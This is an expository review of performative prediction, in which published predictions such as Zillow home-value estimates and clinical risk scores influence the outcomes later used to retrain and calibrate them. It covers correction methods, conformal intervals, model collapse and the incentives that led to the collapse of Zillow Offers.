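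*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that, in general, if a prediction is an exact function of the recorded features, data from one model can't separate the features' effect on the outcome from the prediction's effect without further assumptions about how each works. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) proves a related result for retraining. Features and outcomes recorded under one model don't reveal the risk people would face without it.

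### Several versions of the model

A second version of the model can supply the missing equation. Suppose the website lowers its estimates to $4,000 per square metre, and homes then sell for $3,900. Subtracting one version's equation from the other's gives 400α = 200, so reliance is 0.5 and p is $3,800. The website can do this only if it kept the estimates that people originally saw. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets rarely include the predictions that were in use when the outcomes occurred.

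The subtraction also assumes that p stayed the same. If people's private valuations rose by $100 between the two versions, homes would sell for $3,950 after the update and the website would calculate a reliance of 0.375. An abrupt update reduces this problem, because private valuations change little in a few days. The website can also use homes whose estimates did not change in the update to measure how the market moved. The studies of Zillow used its updates in this way.

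### Learning from logged predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose training a second model to predict outcomes from a case's features and the prediction people saw. Analysts can then enter a different prediction for the same case to estimate what the outcome would have been. With records from a single version of the original model, this works only if the features don't fully determine the prediction.

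Even without deliberate noise, analysts can separate a prediction's effect from the effects of the features behind it if the deployed model is more complicated than the world it describes. Suppose sale prices would rise in a straight line with area if there were no estimates, but the website's formula includes a term for area squared. Any curve in the sale prices must then come from the estimates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this to be common because modern models have more parameters than they need. But a model learns its curves from past outcomes, so many of them probably reflect how prices would behave without estimates. Only the mistaken curves help, and analysts need some way to know that the world is simpler than the model.

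The researchers tested the method on US census data about income, to which they added an artificial influence of known strength. With 200,000 records and an exact link between features and predictions, the second model wrongly attributed all of the features' effect to the prediction. It forecast outcomes under a new model less accurately than an ordinary model that ignored predictions. When the researchers added noise, made the first model more complicated or rounded its predictions, the second model did as well as one trained on data from the new deployment. Its errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the first model's.

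Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method for small updates. Estimating what would happen without any prediction goes much further, and the records contain no such cases. The method also assumes that a prediction affects only the case it describes, but a home's price depends partly on the estimates for neighbouring homes.

Perdomo and colleagues applied the method to Wisconsin's statewide system for warning schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings work, pupils with a high predicted risk should drop out less often than would be expected from their features alone.

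### Decision thresholds

Many organisations act on a score only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20% to a prevention programme. Patients who score 19.9% and 20.1% hardly differ, but only the latter are referred, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold measures the effect of the referral. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

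The usual version assumes that the score and the threshold stay fixed. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, allow both to change. One patient's outcome can then alter the model, and so affect whether a later patient gets treatment. To deal with this, they calculate the score each patient would have received under every version of the model used during the study, and compare patients whose whole set of scores is similar. Updates can even give analysts a comparison they would otherwise lack. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not once it rises to 15%.

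The evidence so far comes from simulations of 3,000 patients in heart-disease prevention. In one, the clinic could refer only 30% of patients and adjusted its threshold to match. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. The estimate was less precise when the clinic recalibrated the model and the outcome was heart disease itself, at 13.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.5) compared with a true effect of 9.0. Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives.

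It assumes that nobody adjusts a patient's details to push the score over the threshold, and that later patients respond to treatment as earlier ones did. The result also applies only near the threshold. A clinic with a 20% threshold can learn whether its programme helps patients whose predicted risk is about 20%. But if it refers everyone above the threshold, it has no untreated patients at 60%, so it can't learn what their risk would be without the programme.

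### Recorded treatments

A score changes a patient's health only through what people do in response. If the records contain those actions, analysts can work out what would have happened had doctors acted as they do without the score. Boeken and colleagues call their procedure repeated regression:

1. Analysts use records from the period with the score to estimate the outcome from the patient's features and treatment, along with anything else that influenced both treatment and outcome.
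2. They find out which treatments doctors choose without the score.
3. They apply the first step's estimates to those treatments, which gives each patient an expected outcome under ordinary care.
4. They fit the new score to these expected outcomes, using only the features that will be available when doctors use it.

The second step can use records from before the score existed. Boeken and colleagues also suggest asking doctors, before they see the score, what they would prescribe. The doctors then see it and decide as usual, so the score doesn't have to be withheld for any patient.

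The earlier example of aspirin and pre-eclampsia shows how the procedure works. Half of the 200 women have a warning sign that only the doctor notices, and doctors without a score treat half of the women with the sign. Suppose that with the score they treat 90% of them:

| Group | Women, with the score | Risk | Women, under ordinary care | Expected cases under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
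| Sign, aspirin | 90 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Sign, no aspirin | 10 | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| No sign, no aspirin | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The expected cases add up to 40, so the procedure recovers the correct risk of 20%. Naive retraining would give 16%.

The procedure works only if doctors record the warning sign. If the records show who took aspirin but not who had the sign, the untreated women appear to have a risk of 12.7%, and the procedure gives about 14.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 16%. If the score led doctors to treat every woman with the sign, the table's second row would have no women with the score, so nobody could estimate the risk in that group.

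Boeken and colleagues prove that correcting the loop requires variables that fully account for the score's influence, measured both with and without the score, unless analysts make further assumptions or have outcomes from people the score did not affect. They acknowledge that this requirement can be restrictive. It is most realistic when software makes the decision, because the software's inputs are a complete list of what the decision is based on.

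The same procedure can evaluate a retrained model before launch. In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, the first model cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%. They estimated in advance that a naively retrained version would raise the rate by 47 percentage points, undoing almost all of the gain.

### Reusing an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a hospital reuse records from a randomised trial of one model to test an updated version. If both models classify a patient as high-risk, the new one would lead to the same treatment, so the patient's result from the old trial still counts. The hospital then needs to recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model classifies as high-risk.

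The researchers compared Mirai, a model that estimates breast-cancer risk from mammograms, with a predecessor. Of the 5% of mammograms Mirai rated riskiest, the predecessor had also flagged 46.6%. They then simulated a trial that offered extra MRI scans to some of the women Mirai flagged. The trial would need 20,392 women without old data. Reusing 9,503 old results would cut new recruitment to 10,889 and save about $2.85 million in scans.

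Agreement depends heavily on what the models predict. Another older model, which estimates breast density rather than cancer risk, flagged only 2.5% of Mirai's high-risk group. Two versions of a sepsis model, differing only in their inputs, agreed on 64.8%.

Agreement between the models isn't enough if patients or care have changed. If more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer, the old results would overstate how many cancers to expect. Nercessian and colleagues also assume that clinicians respond to a given recommendation in the same way, whichever model makes it.

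Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, question that last assumption, because doctors may ignore an alert from a model that has raised many false alarms. They therefore calculate a range for the new model's effect. An exact answer generally requires that, for each kind of patient, some model in the trial gave the same output as the new model and performed equally well overall. If the matching model performed worse, its results give only a lower limit on how well patients would do under the new model, assuming that better performance never makes the same alert less useful. If no model in the trial raised an alert for a certain kind of patient, the data can't show what such an alert would do.

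Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in the original trial, which makes later matches more likely and lets analysts check the assumptions about trust. They also warn against choosing an update by accuracy alone. The figures in their simulation imply survival of 48% with a model that is 62.5% accurate and 71% with one that is 47.5% accurate. The more accurate model alerts doctors to obvious cases they would have noticed anyway.

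Reusing a trial shows whether an update helps patients, but it provides limited data for retraining. The women in the simulated trial who didn't get an MRI would supply outcomes under ordinary care. But a model had flagged all of them, so their records would be of little use for estimating other women's risk.

### Old data, lower weights and labels

The simplest precaution is to keep the records from before the model existed. They are free of its influence, but they become outdated, and mixing them with newer records reduces the bias without removing it. In the first section's example, patients have an untreated risk of 50% and naive retraining settles on a score of 30%. The score would settle at 37.5% if half of the training data always came from before deployment, and at about 47% if nine-tenths did. If a firm keeps adding new records to a fixed stock of old ones, the old share will shrink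 towards zero and the score will drift back towards 30%.

A firm that hasn't launched its model can collect more useful data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions at random while gathering the first outcomes, to see whether the predictions have any effect. This is also an experiment, but it happens before anyone depends on the model.

Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, discuss models that predict whether further treatment could save a dying patient. They suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors saw no prediction or continued treatment despite a poor one. They note that this leaves less data to learn from. It could also introduce bias, since doctors who continue treatment despite a poor prediction may have seen some reason for hope.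 Lowering the weight of influenced records has the same effect as using a larger share of old data. If the hospital has equal numbers of influenced and uninfluenced records and gives the influenced ones half weight, the score in the example settles at 41%.

Knowing what share of people reacted to the prediction helps. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses this share to calculate an upper limit on a retrained model's error, and illustrates the method with data from the German employment service. For a yes-or-no outcome, simple arithmetic gives a rough range for how often it would have occurred without the prediction. If 17% of patients had an emergency admission and the score changed the care of at most 10%, then between 7% and 27% would have had one without the score. A navigation company can see which drivers changed their route, but a hospital often can't tell which treatments a score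 prompted.

All of these measures require the firm to label its data as it collects them. Each record should at least include the model's version, the prediction, whether anyone saw the prediction and what they did next. The firm may be unable to reconstruct these details years later.

### When a model learns from its own output

Generative models, which produce text or images, have a related problem because the web pages they learn from increasingly contain the output of earlier models. Rare kinds of content can then disappear and later models can become less varied, a decline called model collapse. The outcome depends on whether developers keep human data or replace it with model output.

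*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a very simple generative model, a bell curve fitted to numbers. Suppose the first version learns from 100 real numbers, and each later version learns only from 100 numbers that its predecessor generated. Each fit loses about 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 versions only about 37% remains. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add the generated numbers to them, the paper's proof implies that the average variance never falls below 98% of the original, even if no new real data arrive.

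By 2026 researchers broadly agreed on these two cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that accumulating real data mitigates it. Researchers disagreed more about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Turgeman and Tirer prove that any fixed share of fresh real data is enough for their model to reach the truth eventually, even if developers can't tell which data are real. Both results can hold because Turgeman and Tirer assume that the generated data improve as the model does, while a source that never improves keeps adding the same errors.

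The word "collapse" also has more than one meaning. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies it to any model that does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data, so slow learning can count as collapse. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, learning slows once more than half of the new data are synthetic. When 90% are synthetic, their equations imply that halving the typical error takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times when all the data are real.

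Keeping real data works better when a model is trained on generated data than in the hospital example. Generated data only repeat what the model has already learned, so even a little real data can move it towards the truth. In the hospital, the outcomes of treated patients keep pulling the score away from the untreated risk, so the score settles between that risk and the risk with treatment.

Labelling synthetic data would let developers filter it out or give it less weight. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume that developers control the loop, know which model generated the data or have labels. A hospital or property website can log its own predictions, which gives it an advantage over a company that collects text from the web.

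### Does anything compete with a holdout set?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call a holdout set "safe, viable and easily implemented", and their cost theorem favours it over any method with a lasting bias. The methods above have no lasting bias if their assumptions hold exactly:

| Source of the correction | What has to be true | Where this is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Several model versions | Nothing else that affects outcomes changed at the same time | Sudden updates with many cases before and after |
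| A decision threshold | People just above and below it are alike | Automatic rules, for cases near the threshold |
| Recorded treatments | The records include every shared cause of treatment and outcome, and similar people received different treatments | Decisions that software makes from logged inputs |
| An earlier trial | Patients, care and trust in the model are unchanged | Small updates soon after the trial |
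| Data from before deployment | The risks themselves have not changed | Stable conditions and short intervals |

These assumptions will rarely hold exactly, so a correction's usefulness depends on how much bias remains. Suppose a correction leaves the estimate of a 50% risk wrong by 3 percentage points. A holdout set of about 280 similar patients would estimate that risk with a standard error of 3 points, so the correction is about as good as 280 withheld predictions, however many records the hospital has. That could be worthwhile for a small clinic, but a national service can withhold more predictions and would soon get a better estimate from a holdout set.

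The case for a holdout set is strongest when doctors act on things they notice but don't record. It is weaker for a lender whose software sets interest rates from logged inputs, if similar borrowers paid different rates under earlier versions of the software. Even that lender can't learn from its records whether people it has always refused would have repaid.

A firm can also combine the two approaches by fitting its model to corrected records and withholding predictions from a few hundred random cases to check the result. It can't verify most of the assumptions in the table from the old records alone. If the corrected model does much worse on the withheld cases than the firm expected, at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

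## Does reporting uncertainty weaken the loop?

A platform can tell people how far to trust each prediction instead of changing its training data. It usually does this with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome in a stated share of cases. Zillow shows one with its estimates, such as $384,000 plus or minus 7%. An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside it, so a 90% interval should have 90% coverage.

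Developers usually set the width of a reported range from past errors. If 900 of a website's last 1,000 estimates were within 12% of the sale price, the website can report a range of 12% on either side of its next estimate. This method assumes the sale price is a fair test of the estimate, but it isn't a fair test if the estimate influenced the price.

Suppose a website's typical error before launch is $20,000 on homes worth about $1 million. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends about $33,000 either way. Once the website publishes its estimates, buyers and sellers give them a weight of 0.2 (their reliance, α). The typical gap between estimate and sale price shrinks by a fifth, to $16,000, and 96% of sales land inside the interval. The range now looks too wide to the website's analysts, so they cut it to about $26,000 either way, which brings coverage back to 90%.

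If nobody had seen the estimates, only 81% of the same homes would have sold for a price inside the new range. The shortfall grows with reliance:

| Reliance | Width of the interval, relative to launch | Coverage of observed sale prices | Coverage of prices without the estimate's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 59% |
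| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 13% |

Testing the interval on more sales won't reveal the problem, because the website has only prices that people agreed on after they could see the estimate. In medicine, the loop can instead make an interval too wide, because when a warning prevents what it predicts, the observed errors on which the interval is based grow.

### Correcting the stated error

Malik and Manzoor suggest that platforms measure reliance and use it to correct the error they report. In their model the stated variance is (1 − α)² times the variance measured before launch, so the correction divides by the same factor:

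corrected variance = stated variance / (1 − α)²

The platform divides its typical error in dollars by 1 − α, which turns the $16,000 above back into $20,000. The corrected estimate slightly exceeds the algorithm's true error of nearly $19,000, as it did before launch.

In Malik and Manzoor's first example, private errors (σe) are $10,000. A reliance of 0.2 lowers the stated variance from 4σe² to 2.56σe², and without a correction, reliance then climbs to 0.5. The correction divides 2.56σe² by 0.64, so the platform reports 4σe² again and people have no reason to change their reliance. In the second example, the stated variance starts at 2σe², and the correction keeps reliance at one-third instead of letting it rise to 1.

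Sale prices also stay closer to what homes are worth:

| | Measured error of $20,000 at launch | Measured error of $14,100 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Final reliance, uncorrected | 0.50 | 1 |
| Final reliance, corrected | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Typical distance of sale price from value, uncorrected | $9,600 | $13,500 |
| Typical distance of sale price from value, corrected | $5,000 | $5,300 |

With no algorithm, the typical distance is about $4,100, so even reporting the algorithm's error honestly leaves sale prices a little less accurate than they would be without it. People compare the algorithm's error with their own error of $10,000, but they would have removed much of their own by learning from offers. By Malik and Manzoor's formula, sale prices in the first example would be most accurate at a reliance of about 0.05. Sellers might still prefer 0.2 because relying on the estimate saves them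 time.

### How precisely must the platform know reliance?

Small errors in measured reliance matter much more when reliance is high. A platform that puts reliance at 0.5 multiplies its stated variance by 4. If reliance could be between 0.4 and 0.6, the right factor could be between 2.8 and 6.3. In the first example, the typical error to report could then be between $16,700 and $25,000.

The correction is much safer at the 15% reliance that Malik and Manzoor measured for Zillow. If that estimate is off by 3 percentage points either way, the factor stays between 1.29 and 1.49. Near full reliance the correction is unworkable, because the factor rises from 400 at 95% reliance to over 1,100 at 97%. At 100% the formula divides zero by zero, because sale prices no longer contain any information about the algorithm's error. A platform therefore has to start correcting while the loop is still weak.

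A single average can also mislead, because reliance was about 50% for the cheapest homes and 10% for expensive ones. If Zillow corrected every error using the 15% average, the stated error would still be 41% too low for the cheapest homes, where people relied on the estimate most, and would be 6% too high for expensive ones.

A platform that hides its estimates for a random sample of homes doesn't need the formula, because it can set its intervals from the errors on those homes' sales. Those errors are too small only to the extent that estimates for neighbouring homes influenced the sale prices.

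### Were Zillow's ranges too narrow?

Zillow's displayed ranges widened after its update of 15 June 2021, even though the estimates had moved closer to sale prices. Malik and Manzoor compared the three months on either side of it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the displayed range | 22.69% | 24.66% |
| Average error against the sale price | 4.36% | 3.41% |
| 95th-percentile error against the sale price | 23.41% | 16.37% |

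Malik and Manzoor say only that this makes overconfidence "empirically plausible", and there are good reasons not to go further.

Something other than a feedback loop could have made the ranges too narrow. The old range extended about 11% either side of the estimate on average, while one sale price in 20 differed from the estimate by more than 23%. If Zillow meant the range to contain 95% of sale prices, it could probably already tell from ordinary sales records that the range was falling short. A loop of the kind Malik and Manzoor describe would not show up in those records. Zillow may have fixed a calibration mistake or decided to cover a larger share of sales.

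The fall in observed error is also ambiguous, because a rise in reliance from 15% to 34% could explain all of it without any improvement in the algorithm. Such a large rise within months is unlikely, but the sales data alone can't rule it out.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting intervals without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, which real pricing errors rarely do. It works even if the underlying model is poor. Suppose a website has 99 sales that it did not use to fit its model. It sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say $31,000. It reports each new estimate with a range of $31,000 either way. When another home sells, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the error is among the 90 smallest and the sale price falls inside the range.

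The argument requires the new sale to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that the 100 sales were equally likely to have arrived in any order. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that violations are "all too common" and that coverage can then miss its target. Publishing the estimates violates exchangeability if the 99 homes sold before launch and the new one sells afterwards.

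The website could instead use 99 sales from after the launch. Those sales are exchangeable with the next one as long as the website doesn't change the model and people's reactions stay the same. But each time the website retrains the model, the data changes too.

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) give a procedure for that situation. It retrains the model until it is close to a stable point, where further retraining would return the same model. It then deploys that model, collects fresh cases and sets the interval from their errors. If retraining stops a little short of the stable point, coverage at the stable point falls below the target by at most L times the remaining distance.

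L measures the strength of the feedback as an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off score. Suppose that receiving a loan changes a person's chance of repaying other debts on time by 10 percentage points, and that applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving the cut-off by 0.2 changes the decision for a fifth of applicants, so it changes the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points. Dividing 0.02 by 0.2 gives an L of 0.1.

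#### The cost of feedback

Stronger feedback requires more data for the same precision. If Hardt's formula holds, the stable prediction is the part of the risk that the model can't affect, divided by 1 − L. At L = 0.9, an error of 1 percentage point in that part becomes an error of 10 points in the stable prediction. Cutting that error to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases. In general, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as many as L = 0.

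Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations roughly follow this rule. Getting within 2 percentage points of the target coverage took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases. That is about 200 cases without feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7, which many companies could easily collect.

At L = 1 or above, no procedure can guarantee both the target coverage and an interval that rules anything out. The proof uses two almost identical markets. In one, the chance of default is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction, up to 99.9%, and in the other it is always 0.1 points below, down to 0.1%. Retraining drives the first market to near-certain default and the second to near-certain repayment, so a useful forecast must rule out repayment in the first and default in the second. With a hundred cases, nobody could reliably tell which market they were in. More cases would make it possible to distinguish these two markets,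 but for any number of cases there is a pair too similar to tell apart.

This is a worst-case result, so a lender whose feedback exceeds the limit may still get good intervals but can't count on them. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise such a lender to reduce the model's influence on decisions instead of collecting more data.

Another test of the method used a public credit-scoring dataset, with simulated applicants who changed their details in response to the model. As this manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of intervals set from historical data fell well below the 90% target. Intervals set after retraining kept their coverage close to 90%, and were much wider when manipulation was strong.

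#### Which outcomes does the guarantee cover?

The coverage guarantee applies to outcomes the model has influenced. In the housing example with a reliance of 0.5, a conformal interval set from fresh sales would contain 90% of sale prices but only 59% of the prices homes would have fetched without the estimate. At full reliance, an interval of zero width would contain every sale price.

A seller who wants to know what a home will sell for next month needs an interval for the influenced price, because many people in the market are looking at the same website. But someone deciding how much weight to give the estimate needs to know how far off it would be without its own influence. Conformal prediction can provide that only if the calibration cases were not exposed to the estimate.

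Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a guarantee of a different kind, which is useful when software acts on a prediction automatically. They consider a lender that approves low-risk applicants by computer and sends the rest to human reviewers. The lender wants to limit automatic approvals of people who later fall seriously behind on payments, but applicants adapt to whatever cut-off it announces. The method works like this:

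1. The lender starts by sending every application to a human, which makes the computer's losses zero.
2. It uses the latest data to estimate the losses at a looser cut-off.
3. It adds a margin for sampling error, and another for applicants' reactions that grows with the size of the change.
4. It loosens the cut-off as far as the total allows, and collects new data.
5. It repeats this until the next step would be too small to matter.

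Losses stay under the limit at every step with a probability the lender chooses. In a simulation with 2,000 applicants per round, losses stayed under the limit whenever the margin for reactions was large enough. But the lender must choose this margin without knowing how strongly applicants will react. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to pick a generous margin, which makes the process slower but safer.

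Mahrous and Di Pietro object that limiting an average loss does not in general guarantee coverage. It does guarantee coverage if the loss is 1 when the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, a case that Li and colleagues mention. But the proof by Li and colleagues assumes a loss without sudden jumps, so it would need to be extended to apply to this case.

### When the prediction prompts a choice

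A single predicted range for a patient's blood pressure next month is of little use if the doctor will choose a treatment after reading it, because the treatment can change the blood pressure. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore gives a separate range for each possible action, such as each of two drugs the doctor could prescribe.

A cautious doctor choosing between two drugs compares the worst value in each drug's range and picks the drug whose worst value is better. This favours ranges that look good by mistake, so the chosen drug's range can have less than 90% coverage even if each drug's range has 90%. If the two ranges are wrong for different 10% groups of patients, and the doctor always picks the drug with the wrong range when there is one, coverage for the chosen drug falls to 80%. Zheng and Jin instead require 90% coverage for the action chosen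 using the ranges. They prove that picking the best worst case is then the safest rule for someone who knows nothing beyond the ranges. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, their method gave better results than existing ones.

Reporting separate ranges for outcomes with and without treatment would also prevent one of the confusions behind naive retraining, which is mistaking the outlook with treatment for the outlook without it. But estimating the range without treatment requires records of similar untreated patients, and a hospital that follows its model closely may have very few.

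### Do people use the information?

Reporting an accurate interval weakens the loop only if people read it and adjust how much they rely on the prediction. If they look only at the central estimate, correcting the interval won't change sale prices. Malik and Manzoor found that reliance varies with the displayed interval, but this doesn't prove that people respond to it, because a comparison of homes in the market can't fully separate the interval's effect from other differences between the homes.

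The benefit is also modest if people already discount the estimate. If distrust or lack of interest halves everyone's reliance, and the measured variance starts at 2σe², reliance settles at about 0.23 without the correction and 0.17 with it. The correction matters most in a market where people would otherwise take the stated error at face value.

#### Withholding doubtful predictions

In selective prediction, a developer hides a doubtful prediction and leaves the decision to a person, rather than showing the prediction with a wide interval. Developers usually evaluate this method by assuming that people then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

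The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician judged three patients unaided and then six with an AI model that scored each of the three conditions. For three of those six patients, at least one score was potentially harmful, usually because it was wrong. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see all the scores. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful scores.

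These are the results for the conditions with potentially harmful scores:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give unnecessary treatment and to miss needed treatment, a tendency known as automation bias. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

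Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

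Every clinician judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference between unaided and AI-aided decisions. The comparison between the two AI groups was randomized, and their missed-treatment rates were almost identical. The safest reading is that hiding wrong scores prevented unnecessary treatment but not missed treatment. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and also hid a few correct ones. A system in real use would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong, and would probably do worse.

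Jabbour and colleagues discuss a more favourable result from an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which withholding the AI's input reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Participants saw either the whole prediction or none of it, so they never had to reason from a partial set of scores.

These findings support the worry that doctors may react to the missing score in a holdout set, in which case the model could still affect their patients' outcomes. This problem may be smaller in a holdout set than in selective prediction, because a holdout set withholds the entire score for reasons unrelated to the patient. Selective prediction can't replace a holdout set, because it hides the predictions for the cases that are hardest to predict.

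Reporting uncertainty could even create a new loop. Suppose a hospital trains its model on the diagnoses that clinicians record. If clinicians overlook heart failure more often when the model defers, some patients who have it will be recorded as not having it. The next version of the model would then be more confident that similar patients don't have heart failure, and might stop deferring on them.

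### Why the training data stay contaminated

Honest intervals reduce reliance, but any reliance above zero still passes the model's errors into its training data. In the first housing example, the correction holds reliance at 0.2, so an error of $10,000 in the estimate for a group of similar homes adds an error of $2,000 to the next estimate. At the uncorrected reliance of 0.5, it would add $5,000, and the error would fade more slowly.

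Widening an interval also doesn't move its centre. That is tolerable for home prices, where errors in both directions are about equally common, but not for the patients in the first section, whose risk was 50% without treatment and whose score settled at 30%. With 10,000 records, a hospital could report the 30% with a margin of less than 1 percentage point either way. That margin would be accurate for sampling error, but the estimate would still be 20 percentage points below the untreated risk. To move the estimate, the hospital needs unexposed cases or a correction to its records.

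The problem would remain even if sellers knew the estimate's true error and weighted the estimate accordingly. In the first example, they would settle on a reliance of about 0.22, so sale prices would still carry 22% of each error into the next round of training. If the platform made no correction, it would still report a typical error of about $15,600 when the true figure is nearly $19,000. Malik and Manzoor point out that each of these sellers would like the platform to hide its estimates for everyone else's homes, but none would gain from hiding the estimate for their own.

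## Why would a platform adopt these corrections, or refuse to?

A firm that makes a correction hides some predictions, makes some decisions it expects to be worse, or admits to a larger error now, and gets a better model later. A firm that bore the whole cost and kept the whole benefit would only have to compare the two, but many firms share one or the other with their users. If a correction costs $1 million and leads to decisions worth $3 million more, a lender that keeps the whole benefit gains $2 million. A website that pays the whole cost but can turn only a fifth of the benefit into revenue loses $400,000, so it has no financial reason to make the correction, even though its users would gain far more than it lost.

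The table shows who pays for wrong predictions in five kinds of business, and what the firm can see if it makes no correction:

| Firm | Who pays for a wrong prediction | What the firm sees |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | The company and the merchants who use it | Frauds it missed, but not good payments it blocked |
| Lender | The lender if a borrower defaults, and also the applicant if it refuses a good one | Defaults, but not good borrowers it refused |
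| Property website | Buyers and sellers | An error that is too small |
| House-flipper using its own estimates | Mostly the flipper | Its profit or loss on each home |
| Hospital | Patients | Outcomes that its doctors have already changed |

### Do advertising and house-flipping reward an uncorrected loop?

Malik and Manzoor think that both of a property website's usual sources of revenue discourage correction. Most revenue comes from advertising by estate agents and other local businesses. A small stated error makes an estimate seem more informative, which probably attracts visitors and therefore advertisers. Withholding estimates would risk some of this revenue.

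Some websites have also bought homes, renovated them and quickly resold them, a practice called iBuying. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the sellers who gain most from heavy reliance on an algorithm are impatient, good at pricing and indifferent to risk. They argue that an iBuyer fits this description, since its random gains and losses should average out over hundreds of homes. They cite the growing number of investors in the housing market as loose support. Investors made 18% of US home purchases in the third quarter of 2021, though they could have had many other reasons to buy.

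This is informed speculation, not a result of the model, in which the platform makes no strategic choices. Malik and Manzoor acknowledge this and leave a proper study of the platform's incentives to others.

The risk of losing advertising revenue is a stronger reason not to publish the true error than not to measure it. Premier Agent, the Zillow product that connects estate agents with potential customers, brought in about $1.4 billion in 2021, or $13 for each of the 104 million homes with an estimate. Homes for sale attract more attention than others. But even if each one brought in 100 times the average, and hiding its estimate drove away every visitor, hiding the estimates for 1,000 homes to measure the error would cost only about $1.3 million. Zillow reported a profit of $545 million that year for the segment that includes Premier Agent.

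Publishing the corrected error could hurt a platform more. With a reliance of 15%, the correction would raise the median error Zillow claimed for homes not on the market from 6.9% to about 8.1%, so a rival with the same algorithm and no correction would look more accurate. The most popular website also has the most to lose, because people rely more on an estimate they see often. Without corrections, a less popular website with the same true error of 8.1% but a reliance of only 5% would report 7.7%, while the popular one would report 6.9%.

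Platforms don't always act on these incentives. Whatever its reasons, Zillow widened its displayed ranges in June 2021, when it was both selling advertising and flipping houses.

The house-flipping argument is weaker, because a flipper pays for most of its own errors unless reliance is very high. If it overpays for a home by $10,000 because its estimate was too high, and reliance is 15%, it recovers only $1,500 when it resells. Sellers are also more likely to accept offers that are too high. If half of a flipper's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, and sellers accept 18% of the high ones and 2% of the low ones, the flipper overpays by $16,000 on average. This gives a flipper good reason to find out its true error, but it could use that figure in its own bidding and still publish a smaller one.

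### What went wrong at Zillow Offers?

Zillow ran an iBuying business, Zillow Offers, for about three and a half years. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced its closure and reported a quarterly loss of $422 million in the segment, including a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had at first blamed a labour shortage and, just before the closure, was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The Real Deal (2022), a property trade publication, put the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

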